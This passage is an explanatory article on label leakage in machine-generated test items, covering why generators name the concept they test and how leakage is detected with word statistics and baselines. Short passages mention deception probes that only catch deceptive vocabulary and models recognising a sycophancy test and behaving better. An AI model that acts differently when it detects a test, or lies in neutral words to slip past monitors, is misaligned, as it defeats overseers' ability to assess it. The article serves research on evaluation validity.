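# Label leakage in generated test data: when synthetic scenarios reveal the concept they test

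## What does it mean for a generated test item to give away its label?

Label leakage occurs when anything in a test item lets a program find the recorded answer without the ability or understanding that the test's makers want to measure. This has become a practical worry because researchers now use language models, the programs behind chatbots, to write test items. Someone who wants to know whether software can recognise guilt, or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), needs many texts that express it and many that do not. People write such texts slowly, whereas Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, had two language models write about two million short stories for roughly $500. But a model told to write about guilt may well use the word "guilt", or the words that usually surround it, and a program can then pass the test by matching vocabulary.

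### From instruction to score

A researcher chooses a *construct*, or *concept*, which is the property to be measured, such as an emotion, a value, a diagnosis or a kind of misbehaviour. The researcher tells a language model, the *generator*, to write a text that expresses the construct. The researcher stores this text, called an *item* or *scenario*, with a *label*, the recorded answer. Another system must then infer the label from the text.

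A generated item's label usually comes from the instruction used to write it. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025), a study of how to trace machine-written data in later products, gives a template that begins "Write a {label} review for the movie {title}". The word that fills the first slot becomes the right answer. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write twelve stories for each of 171 emotion words on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in total. They manually checked ten stories for each of thirty emotions. For nearly all the rest, the label records what the model was told to write, and no reader has confirmed that the story fits it.

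Scherbakov and colleagues gave their generators slightly more structure. A one-sentence description contrasts a concept with its opposite, such as genuine goal pursuit versus exploiting a reward system for credit. The generator writes a shared setup and then two stories from it, one for each side. This is meant to produce a *matched pair*, two items alike in wording and topic that differ only in whether the concept is present.

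The system that recovers the label may be a classifier, which sorts texts into categories, or a language model that answers a question about the text. It may also be a *probe*, a simple and usually linear classifier that predicts a property from a language model's activations. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

Researchers report the outcome in a few standard numbers. *Accuracy* is the share of items that get the right answer, and it means little unless one knows what guessing would achieve. *F1* covers one construct at a time. For guilt, it combines precision, the share of texts labeled guilt that do express it, with recall, the share of guilt texts that the classifier found. F1 is low if either is low, but a classifier can still get a fairly high F1 by labeling every text guilt if guilt is common in the data. Meque, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Guilt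 Detection in Text*, collected 4,622 human-written texts, about half of them expressing guilt. One of their classifiers, tested on texts from a source it had not trained on, found every guilt text but had an accuracy of only 0.50. It had evidently labeled everything guilt, yet its F1 was 0.67. The best of their classifiers that count words and short phrases had an F1 of 0.72, only slightly higher. Its accuracy of 0.68 is better evidence that it can detect guilt, because guessing would get only about half the texts right.

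*AUC* measures how well scores separate two groups, without setting a cutoff between yes and no. For guilt, it is the chance that a random guilt story scores higher than a random other story, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The same result can look quite different in AUC and in accuracy. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) took stories about twelve emotions and represented each story as an average of *static word vectors*. A static word vector is a list of numbers that a program learns for a word from the words that appear near it in text, and it stays the same in every context. The method separated each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. When it had to pick one of the twelve emotions, it was right 41 to 51% of the time, against 8.3% for a uniform guess. A method like this, which uses only word counts or word vectors, is a *text-only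 baseline*. Its score shows how much of a task vocabulary alone can solve.

### One story about guilt, three ways

Suppose the construct is guilt and the generator produces this:

> Daniel scraped his neighbour's car while reversing out of the drive. He drove on to work without leaving a note. He felt guilty all day. In the evening he rang her bell.

The second version is identical except for its third sentence, which becomes "All day he was full of remorse." The third version drops the name and its synonyms:

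> Daniel scraped his neighbour's car while reversing out of the drive. At the gate that evening he gave her an ashamed glance and hurried past. His conscience kept him awake. In the morning he went round to confess and beg her forgiveness.

| Giveaway in the text | A reader | A search for "guilt" and its inflections | A word-counting classifier trained on other guilt stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| "guilty" | recovers guilt | finds it | recovers guilt |
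| "remorse" | recovers guilt | misses it, unless the search list has synonyms | recovers guilt if "remorse" occurred in training |
| "ashamed glance", "conscience", "confess" | recovers guilt | misses it, even with synonyms | very probably recovers guilt |

The first two versions show *name leakage*, which runs through the construct's own name, its inflections or direct synonyms. The third shows *vocabulary leakage*: none of its words names guilt, but they tend to turn up where guilt does. (The border can move. Some emotion schemes list shame as a separate emotion from guilt, and a researcher whose scheme merges them would count "ashamed" as a name.)

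The words that typically accompany an emotion are easy to document. In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had people label 58,000 Reddit comments by emotion and computed which words were most typical of each. For remorse, these were "sorry", "regret", "apologies", "apologize" and "guilt". Sofroniew and colleagues found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the internal direction for "guilty" most strongly promotes the output words "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed".

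A reader instead infers guilt from what happened. Daniel did the damage, should have owned up to it, and did not. A classifier that only counts words cannot tell who did what, and would label the third version the same way if its words were shuffled. One real text in Meque and colleagues' collection reads "Someone told a lie that I had stolen his money." The writer is the person wronged and the label is no guilt, but the classifier predicted guilt, probably because of the word "stolen". It also failed to detect guilt in a text whose writer had lost his temper with his girlfriend and upset her, where only the events indicate guilt.

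Generated or hand-made items can convey their label through events in the same way. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote twelve prompts meant to evoke an emotion without naming it. In the guilt prompt, the speaker forgot his mother's birthday and she found out that he was at a party. The only feeling word in the prompt is "terrible", which is associated with fear in the Reddit comments.

### What leakage damages

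The harm depends on what the items are for. If they are used to train a classifier, the harm shows up later, on real text. A classifier trained on guilt stories that all contain the word "guilty" is unlikely to learn anything else, and it will miss the guilt in a story about a forgotten birthday that never uses the word. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) compared real patent texts with the output of six generators and found a label's name in 50% of the real documents and in 79 to 91% of the synthetic ones. But the size of this surplus for a given label had little correlation with how much synthetic training data helped on that label (rank correlations between −0.14 and +0.09). A surplus of label names is a reason to check for shortcut learning, but the results may depend on something else.

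If the items are used to score a detector that already exists, leakage makes the score misleading. A probe that responds only to the word "guilty" would do very well on the first version of Daniel's story, and its AUC would look just like that of a probe that tracks guilt. Scherbakov and colleagues chose their 1,036 concept pairs with AI monitoring in mind. A deception probe that had learned only the vocabulary of deception would fail to catch a model that lies in neutral words, so it matters that they also tested their probes on real chats and web pages.

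A behavioural test uses a scenario to draw out a behaviour and judges the model's reply, without asking the model for a label. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) describes a sycophancy item in which a user with a flawed business plan claims experience at a startup accelerator. The model passes if it maintains its criticism and fails if it gives way to the claimed authority. If the user's message also contained a line about how assistants always flatter people, a model could recognise the test and behave accordingly, and the pass would be weak evidence of how it would treat an ordinary founder. This kind of leakage makes a model look better behaved than it is. Human reviewers filtered the paper's scenarios for realism, but outside raters still found them only moderately plausible, partly because some were deliberate attacks.

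### Leakage and contamination

Label leakage is easy to confuse with *contamination*, in which test items appear in a model's training data. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), experimenters gave four base models (models trained only to continue text) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other items from the same test, including answers, that appeared nowhere in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. When the experimenters marked every reproduced item wrong, the model's average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last.

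There may be nothing wrong with the wording of those items. They helped the model only because it had seen them before. A leaking item helps any solver the first time, even a word counter that has never seen a benchmark. Keeping a test secret or writing a new one therefore protects against memorisation but not against leakage, because a new story containing the word "guilty" leaks exactly as much as an old one.

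The field's terms make it easy to confuse label leakage with contamination. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses "leakage" for any use of information that a model should not have, including contamination. *DCR* (2025), a method for quantifying contamination, has a category called "label level contamination", which means that the model trained on test items together with their answers, not that the items themselves give away their labels.

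*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) defines contamination as information correlated with the answer reaching the system by some route other than the claimed capability. A giveaway word in a test item would seem to meet this definition, but it doesn't fit well into any of the paper's five types, which trace the information either to training or to something the system fetches during the test, such as an answer key on the web. The paper also excludes cases where a model recognises that it is being tested, because the model gains no information about the answer.

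### An old problem in educational testing

Test designers knew about giveaway wording long before language models existed. In *Effects of Violating Item Construction Principles*, McMorris, Brown and colleagues (1972) built two forms of a social studies test. Half the items in each form contained a cue to the answer, a grammatical slip, or an answer option whose length gave it away. These faulty items were easier than the items without faults.

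The standard name for the problem, *construct-irrelevant variance*, comes from the psychologist Samuel Messick. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) uses the term for differences in scores that come from something other than the construct being tested. Some of this variance makes a test too hard, as when poor reading lowers scores on a history exam. The opposite, construct-irrelevant easiness, arises when "extraneous clues in item or task formats" let people answer correctly for the wrong reasons, or when some examinees already know the passage on a reading test. Label leakage corresponds to the first kind of easiness and contamination to the second, and both can make scores too high.

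Evaluators of language models have been slow to adopt this. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found widespread gaps in construct validity, the evidence that a score means what people take it to mean. Generated tests add another difficulty, since an item can follow every guideline and still be too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), Gill, Ravichander and Marasović had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two demanding reading tests. In their samples, 73% of the questions for one test and 89% for the other met the original guidelines, yet models scored higher on the generated versions than on the human-written ones. Leakage is one possible reason, and simpler questions are another.

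### When the name belongs in the text

People do name their feelings and motives. "Guilty of doing this tbph", a real Reddit comment in Demszky and colleagues' collection, is labeled remorse. Barenholtz removed every comment containing an emotion word, a synonym or a related form from that collection, which eliminated about a quarter of the comments. Half of the real patent documents contain the name of a label. A test meant to represent such material should therefore include some label names, and a program that labels "I feel guilty" as "guilt" is correct.

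An item can also hint at its label without naming it, and it is harder to judge whether that gives the label away. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, work on programs that read the description of a court case and list the sections of law that apply. In one of their examples, the answer is two sections of the Indian Penal Code on forged documents. The description never uses the word "forgery", but it alleges that the accused acted "dishonestly and fraudulently", which is close to the wording of one of the sections. A lawyer would read that phrase as the allegation that brings the section into play, though a test designer may see it as a clue to the label.

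Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious", and treated validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. On that view, an item can fairly include the word "guilty" if the score is taken to show only that a program can detect stated guilt. The word becomes leakage if the score is taken to show that the program can infer guilt from conduct, or if generated items name the feeling far more often than the texts they stand in for.

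Removing every clue can also threaten a test's validity. Messick's other major threat to validity is construct underrepresentation, in which a test is too narrow for what it claims to cover. A guilt test in which nobody ever admits to guilt could be an example. Real text doesn't reliably reveal the emotion it expresses, either. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, asked people to submit their own social media posts, including images, and to say which of six emotions each expressed. Other readers recovered those emotions with an average F1 of only 0.47, ranging from 0.60 for sadness to 0.35 for surprise.

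## Why do language models write the label into the text?

An annotator labels a regretful Reddit comment "remorse" after someone has written it. When a language model generates a test item, it receives the label first, and everything it writes depends on that label.

### From the label to likely words

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token it knows, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws one at random in proportion. For a story made of tokens w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, this gives

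P(story | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × P(w₃ | prompt, w₁, w₂) × …

A language model conditions every token on the prompt, so a label in the prompt can influence all of them. The label usually is in the prompt. *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (2025) uses a template that asks for a tweet and supplies the emotion with the sentence "The emotion of twitter is {label}". If the label is "guilt", words that tend to accompany guilt in the model's training text, including "guilty", become more probable. Nothing in the prompt discourages naming the emotion. The paper's template for film reviews also requires the sentence to match its label, and the safest way to meet that requirement is to make the label obvious. Once "guilty" appears in the text, it becomes context for every later token and makes "conscience" and "sorry" even more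 likely.

The *temperature*, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities, partly determines how much the most likely words dominate. If "guilty" is twice as likely as "uneasy" at a temperature of 1, it is four times as likely at 0.5, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable token. Raising the temperature helps only up to a point. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), which presents a collection of about two million stories per language, reports that particular phrases stay overrepresented even at high temperatures. Its prompts therefore specify the first letter and part of speech of each story's opening word.

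The party game Taboo gives some idea of how strongly language models tend to use obvious words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) used 194 Italian cards from the game, each with a word to describe and five related words that the player may not say. They asked two open models to describe the words without telling them which words were forbidden. Only 25 to 34% of the descriptions avoided the forbidden words and their derived forms. It is easier to give a word away when describing it for someone to guess than when writing a story, but a prompt that asks for a clear expression of guilt sets a fairly similar task.

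### Why the result is more typical than real text

A collection of real texts about guilt has many authors, who did different things and wrote about them for different reasons. Some of the texts barely concern guilt. A generated collection may come from a single model given nearly the same prompt each time, so its variety has to come from the rest of the prompt and from random sampling.

Chat models are poor at being random. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and then asked them to write something on any subject. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the same joke about atoms for 11 of 15 secret words. Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to avoid anything associated with its word, set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse. Models also repeat themselves when writing about groups of people. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) compares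 how often models use a word when the prompt names a group and when it names none. The most overused words followed familiar stereotypes about the groups' warmth and competence, and the texts were similar in structure.

Classifiers can learn these habits. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* describes a test for whether a classifier's training data included generated text. It assumes that such a classifier will be unusually confident about other generated texts. With 200 queries per classifier, the test was right about 87% of the time on average. The patterns evidently help to predict labels, though they may lie in structure as well as vocabulary.

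### Words that were not meant to matter

Besides the label, a generation prompt may define the construct, list other constructs or explain what the data are for, and these words tend to influence the model's output too. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call this *semantic leakage* in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*. In one of their examples, GPT-4o completed "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with "eucalyptus leaves", which koalas eat.

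To measure the effect, they ran 109 prompts of this kind with and without the irrelevant concept and checked which completion was closer in meaning to that concept. The *Leak-Rate* is the percentage of cases in which the completion written with the concept is closer, with ties counting half, so 50% means no effect. Across 13 models, it ranged from 67 to 78% on one measure of similarity and from 73 to 86% on another. Among the Llama models, instruction-tuned versions generally leaked more than their base models, and lower temperatures generally meant more leakage. Both findings are a concern for test makers, who mostly use instruction-tuned models.

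Language models can leak a concept even into text about a different person, so building a coherent character, such as a koala enthusiast with odd tastes, probably doesn't fully explain the leakage. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this with prompts about two people, such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. In a second experiment, the models guessed the gender of someone who had merely walked past a place such as a flower shop. For concepts stereotypically associated with women, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% with a neutral sentence to 34.8%. Across all concepts, walking past had 73% of the effect of engaging with the concept, for example by going in and shopping.

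A generator may well write a construct into a whole scene even when the prompt assigns it to one character or mentions it only in passing. This leaks the label when the construct's name is in the prompts for positive items and absent from the others. Scherbakov and colleagues' generators instead worked from a sentence that named both a concept and its opposite. If both ideas spread through both stories of a pair, the stories become harder to tell apart.

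### Why a ban on the word is unreliable

To prevent leakage, a prompt can tell the generator not to use the concept's name, as Sofroniew and colleagues did in capital letters for their emotion stories. But the prompt then has to contain the name, and the instruction has to outweigh everything in the prompt that makes the name likely.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often it does. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and 2,500 prompts with one natural single-word answer, such as "The capital of France is". Rana first computed the probability P₀ that the model would give this answer, then forbade the word and sampled 16 new answers per prompt, 40,000 in total. The model broke the ban in 5% of samples where P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% where it was at least 0.8. The fitted curve is

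P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀)),

though individual prompts vary widely around it.

When a model uses a word it was told to avoid, the ban usually had too little effect. Among prompts with P₀ of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 where the model's most likely answer obeyed, and by only 0.19 where it did not. Another popular explanation is that naming a word primes the model to say it, but this accounts for a minority of failures. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the failures and in 13% of the successes.

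A story gives a model many more ways to avoid a word than a one-word answer does, but also more chances to use it by mistake. If each of 20 sentences had an independent 2% chance of naming the emotion, about a third of the stories would name it. The same Qwen model wrote the emotion stories that Barenholtz used, under Sofroniew and colleagues' ban. The stories' creator had to discard 493 of 1,300 texts, almost all because they named an emotion.

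Other models do better. When Candussio and colleagues told their Taboo players which words to avoid, 91% of descriptions from Gemma 3 4B complied, as did 72% from gpt-oss-20b when it answered directly and 97% when it reasoned first. The errors that remained after reasoning were all derived forms of forbidden words. Compliance also depends on the rule. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports compliance above 99% with programming rules that matched a model's defaults, and about 9 percentage points lower with rules that went against them. The paper suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", which would favour telling a generator what to show instead of what to leave out.

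Software can also enforce a ban. Candussio and colleagues blocked forbidden words as the models wrote, by setting the probability of those words' tokens to zero. Gemma then complied at least 96% of the time. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b complied only 82% of the time, largely because it wrote the word it was supposed to make others guess, which was not on the list of blocked words.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, ran into a related problem when they studied whether one model's preference for an animal can pass to another model that never sees the animal's name. The second model wrote lists of made-up words, and the first scored them. Filters rejected lists containing the animals' names. But in one of the 48 experimental settings, which pitted warblers against slugs, 13 to 18% of early lists contained words like "squishy", "goo" and "slithery", which a filter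 on names alone can't catch. The writing model already tended to produce these words, and the model that preferred slugs rewarded them. Kim and Choi's other 17 positive results hold up without this setting, so the leak did little harm to their conclusion.

### What remains when the model obeys

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) measured probabilities instead of examining finished texts. They gave nine open models 5,000 prompts containing "do not mention X", followed by varying amounts of other text. In most of the models, X was more probable soon after the ban than after a long stretch of other text, and the effect was strongest when that text was related to the topic. The largest instruction-following model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no effect. Models often make recently mentioned words more probable, so the effect may come from the mention of X rather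 than the prohibition. This distinction hardly matters to a test maker, because a ban that names the word also mentions it.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, compared prompts that mention a concept, forbid it or leave it out. They kept only the cases in which the model obeyed. Probes could still detect the forbidden concept in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B far better than when the prompt had never mentioned it, and the texts were measurably closer in meaning to the forbidden concept. In their example, a model told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives may well write about chopping and cutting boards.

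The clearest evidence in finished stories comes from Holtzman and West. They told models not to mention their secret word or hint at it, and the word never appeared in any story. The same model then read two stories and had to pick the one written with a given secret. Five of seven models chose correctly in 64 to 79% of trials, where chance is 50%. One story written with the secret "violin" describes "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". All five models tested with the secret in the user's message, where generation prompts often put the label, were more accurate that way. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 78 to 94%.

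A stricter instruction to avoid every related theme and image made most models overcorrect. With "patience" as the secret, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man smashing plates and speeding down a highway. Readers now tended to pick the wrong story. Accuracy fell well below 50% for six of the seven models, so reversing the guess would often have identified the secret. Holtzman and West think a model has to attend to a word to avoid it, and that with a short prompt and little randomness, small choices of setting or imagery then lean towards the word or away from it. This is a hypothesis, but telling models to focus on a decoy word did shift some of the leakage to the decoy. The models in their study could write about any subject, whereas a test generator has to express the construct without naming it, so it has even less chance of keeping the construct's vocabulary out.

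### Leaks outside the scenario

The label can also reach the model under test by routes unrelated to the story. One is *few-shot examples*, solved cases placed in a prompt as examples to imitate. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* gave its generators three real patents with the target labels before they wrote their own, and synthetic patents name their labels more often than real ones do. If the examples name the label, imitating them includes naming it.

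Answer options can leak the label by repeating a word from the story or by differing in length, a cue that McMorris and colleagues studied in 1972. File names can leak it even more simply, since an AI agent that opens "guilt_017.txt" can tell which concept is being tested without reading the file.

Canedo and Chethan (2026) document two such leaks in *Self-Reflective APIs*. In their experiment, AI agents used an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another) to convert recipes under unusual rules, and the API rejected faulty requests. They tested whether agents recover better when the error message includes a structured suggestion than when it only explains the problem in plain English. In an early version of the experiment, agents did about equally well with both kinds of message.

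The plain-English messages contained the solutions, such as the exact brand of flour or the precomputed amount of an ingredient. Canedo and Chethan rewrote them to give only the diagnosis, for example that the recipe needs a certified gluten-free brand. The gap between the conditions still didn't widen as expected, which led them to the second leak. The script that ran the experiment copied each task's description and success criteria into the agent's prompt. According to one of these notes, which were meant for the experimenters, the agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream. Because every condition included such notes, they raised the baselines and hid the benefit of the suggestions.

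With both leaks closed, structured suggestions raised success from 60% to 97% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 47% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The smaller gain for GPT-4o mini could have been due to chance.

Canedo and Chethan attribute the second leak to the same author writing both the tasks and the rules for checking them. Somebody who knows what counts as correct will describe the task in those terms, so the description matches the answer key. The same could easily happen when one language model writes a scenario, its title and its scoring guide in a single response.

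The paper comes with a script that searches every field the agent can see for known answers, taken from the checking code, and for telltale phrases from a hand-made list. It can run automatically before each experiment, but it finds only what is on its lists. Canedo and Chethan acknowledge that an honest diagnosis narrows the possible fixes. They also urge caution about a second test, on a billing system whose rules they had written themselves, in which agents with structured suggestions succeeded every time.

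## How is label leakage detected and measured?

Canedo and Chethan released a script that checks for leakage with a string search, the method that takes the least effort and is the easiest to evade. Other checks can find giveaway words that nobody thought to list, but their results are harder to interpret.

### Searching for the name

Searching for name leakage requires a list of synonyms and derived forms of the concept's name. WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, can supply most of these. Barenholtz took the 27 emotion names in GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, and added their WordNet synonyms and derived forms, for a total of 244 words.

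The number of label names found in generated texts should be compared with the number in real texts, which contain them too. Half of the real patents in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* did. A generator that overuses the names doesn't necessarily leak the labels, because a name gives away a label only if it is more common in items with that label than in the rest. If every story in a test contained "guilty", including the stories about joy, the word wouldn't help a classifier.

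A search misses vocabulary leakage, as in the third version of Daniel's story. It also flags "The jury found him guilty", although the man may feel no guilt.

### Words that go with one label

A program can instead check whether each word in the collection appears more often with one label than with the others. Most methods for this come from research on *natural language inference*, a task in which a program classifies pairs of sentences by whether the first, the *premise*, makes the second, the *hypothesis*, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The best-known collection is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, with 570,000 pairs. Crowd workers saw a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label, so, like a generator, they knew the label before they wrote the text.

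The simplest statistic is the share of a word's occurrences that have a given label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, called words with a very high share "give-aways".

Suppose a generator has written 1,200 stories, 100 for each of 12 emotions. "Tears" occurs in 60 of them, and 30 of those 60 have the label "sad". The share is 1/2, whereas a word unrelated to sadness would have a share of about 1/12. *Pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, expresses the difference as a ratio on a logarithmic scale:

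PMI(word, label) = log₂ [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ] = log₂ [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

For "tears" and "sad", this is log₂ (1/2 ÷ 1/12) = log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. An unrelated word scores about 0, and each additional bit means the share has doubled.

PMI doesn't account for how often a word occurs. If "heirloom" appears only once in the collection, in a sad story, it scores log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. That is higher than the score for "tears", even though a single occurrence would land in a sad story one time in twelve by chance. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by adding 100 to every count before computing PMI. Here, that would reduce the score for "heirloom" to almost zero, but it would also cut the score for "tears" to about 0.3 bits. Smoothing this heavy is better suited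 to half a million sentences than to 1,200 stories.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard significance test instead:

z = (p − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here p is the share of the word's occurrences that have the label, p₀ is the share to expect if the word carried no information, and n is the number of occurrences. With balanced labels, p₀ is one divided by the number of labels, so it is 1/3 for SNLI and 1/2 for a test with equal numbers of guilt and no-guilt stories. For "tears", p₀ is 1/12 and

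z = (0.5 − 0.083) / √(0.083 × 0.917 / 60) ≈ 11.7

The share of sad stories is nearly 12 standard errors above what chance would produce.

When thousands of words are tested, some will pass by luck, so Gardner and colleagues apply a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of words. With 5,000 words and an overall error rate of 1%, a word needs a z of about 4.6 to pass.

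| Word (invented data) | Stories with the word | Labeled sad | PMI with "sad" | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tears | 60 | 30 | 2.6 bits | 11.7 |
| heirloom | 1 | 1 | 3.6 bits | 3.3 |
| night | 300 | 50 | 1.0 bits | 5.2 |

The test correctly rejects "heirloom" and flags "night", a common word that appears slightly more often in sad stories and that a PMI ranking would place far down the list. SNLI has many words like this. The two words with the highest z for neutral hypotheses are "for" and "to", probably because crowd workers often made a sentence neutral by adding a purpose.

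The formula is unreliable for rare words because it assumes that a word occurs many times. *CKBP v2* (2023), a test of whether programs can tell plausible commonsense statements from implausible ones, ignored words that occur fewer than 20 times. It flagged 83 of 3,852 words and concluded that the test has relatively few giveaways.

A dataset may have few flagged words simply because it is small. Gardner and colleagues show why with a simple model of a biased writer. There are two labels, and in an unbiased dataset "amazing" would occur equally often with both. Whenever the writer thinks of a negative example that contains "amazing", they discard it with probability r and start again. The share of positive examples among those with the word is then 1 / (2 − r), which is two thirds if r is 0.5. Collecting more examples from the same writer makes this bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce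 it. At a z-score threshold of 4.6, a word that occurs 100 times needs a share of 73% to be flagged, and a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 52.3%.

Generated stories can also cause the opposite error, a z that is too large for the evidence. The formula treats every occurrence as independent, but a generator that reuses the same few scenes may produce 30 sad stories with "tears" that are variations on only three.

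### What word counts can solve together

A word may be strongly associated with a label and still predict it poorly on its own. "Tears" appears in only 30 of the 100 sad stories, and half of the stories that contain it are not sad. A text-only classifier shows how well all the words together predict the label.

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared a typical bag-of-words classifier with methods that detect concepts in a model's activations. The classifier splits each text at the spaces, counts the words, and uses logistic regression to learn a weight for each word. It then adds up the weights of the words in a text. Wu and colleagues note that this method exploits statistical biases in machine-written data. Its average AUC was 0.914, against 0.942 for the best detector. A common variant, *TF-IDF*, reduces the influence of words that occur in many of the texts, such as "the".

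The classifier must be tested on items it did not train on, and holding out whole topics is safer. Barenholtz held out 25 of 100 topics, so the method couldn't succeed by learning how the generator writes about guilt in one particular setting. Length is also a useful feature to include. Gururangan and colleagues found that about half of SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

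In natural language inference, researchers can run this check by hiding the premise and showing the classifier only the hypothesis. Since the label describes the relation between the two sentences, the classifier should do no better than guessing. Gururangan and colleagues used a classifier that counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied sources, it scored 52 to 54%, compared with 35%.

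Poliak and colleagues also tested a neural classifier that read only one sentence from each pair. On six of ten collections, it did better than always guessing the most common label. It scored 69.0% on SNLI. On one collection built automatically from older data, it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for a system that read both sentences (80.6%).

The giveaway words show how the crowd workers wrote their sentences. To contradict a caption, they often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Many captions described dogs, so "cat" also became a sign of contradiction. For entailments, they replaced details with more general words, such as "animal" for "dog". They may have got this idea from their instructions, which included the similarly general example "There are animals outdoors".

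Poliak and colleagues asked that future reports on such datasets include the hypothesis-only baseline, and many did. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) gives hypothesis-only scores next to scores for the full input. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) used these scores to compare ways of collecting data. In *AmericasNLI* (2021), a three-label test in Indigenous languages of the Americas, the best hypothesis-only classifier was still right 44% of the time.

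In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) then repeated the experiment with language models as the writers. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B essentially the same instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. They also fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to classify hypotheses without seeing the premises. It was right on 86 to 96% of the generated hypotheses and 72% of the human-written ones.

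A simple classifier also needed far fewer words to label the generated data. Given only the ten most informative words, it exceeded 60% accuracy on each model's data, while on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs, usually to contradict a premise in which people were doing something else. Two of the words that gave away Llama's neutral hypotheses, "Someone" and "catch", came from the example in the prompt.

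Test makers should therefore run the same baseline on human-written text wherever possible. A score of 72% on generated hypotheses would be bad in absolute terms but no worse than SNLI, while a score of 96% means that the generator has added leakage.

### Averaged word vectors

If "contrite" appears in a test story but not in the training data, a word-counting classifier has no weight for it. Static word vectors can help, because "contrite" and "remorseful" appear in similar contexts and so have similar vectors.

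Barenholtz, who represented each story by the average of its word vectors, turned these averages into detectors in two ways. For the *story direction*, one takes the average vector of the guilt stories in the training set and subtracts the average for the other emotions. The *word direction* requires no stories. It uses only the vectors of the emotion names:

direction(guilt) = vector("guilt") − average vector of the other 11 names

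score(story) = average word vector of the story · direction(guilt)

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. A high score means that the story's words tend to appear near the same words as "guilt" does. In both cases, Barenholtz first removed the main patterns of variation found in neutral dialogues to reduce the effect of general differences in style.

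The word direction is a good test for vocabulary leakage because it can't have learned patterns specific to one generator. If it identifies a story's label, the story's words must be associated with the label's name in ordinary text. On stories written under instructions not to name the emotion, it separated each emotion from the others with an average AUC of 0.75 to 0.80.

Word vectors can also reveal leakage that weaker checks underestimate. Another group wrote sentences about painful situations, along with matched controls, and independent reviewers tested whether surface features such as keywords could tell the two apart. Their best AUC on the main set was 0.73, and they concluded that vocabulary did not explain the difference. Barenholtz's averaged vectors reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88 on the same sentences.

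Like a word counter, the method ignores word order, and it gives "sharp" the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz therefore treats the results as a lower bound on what word associations can achieve.

### A common scale for different checks

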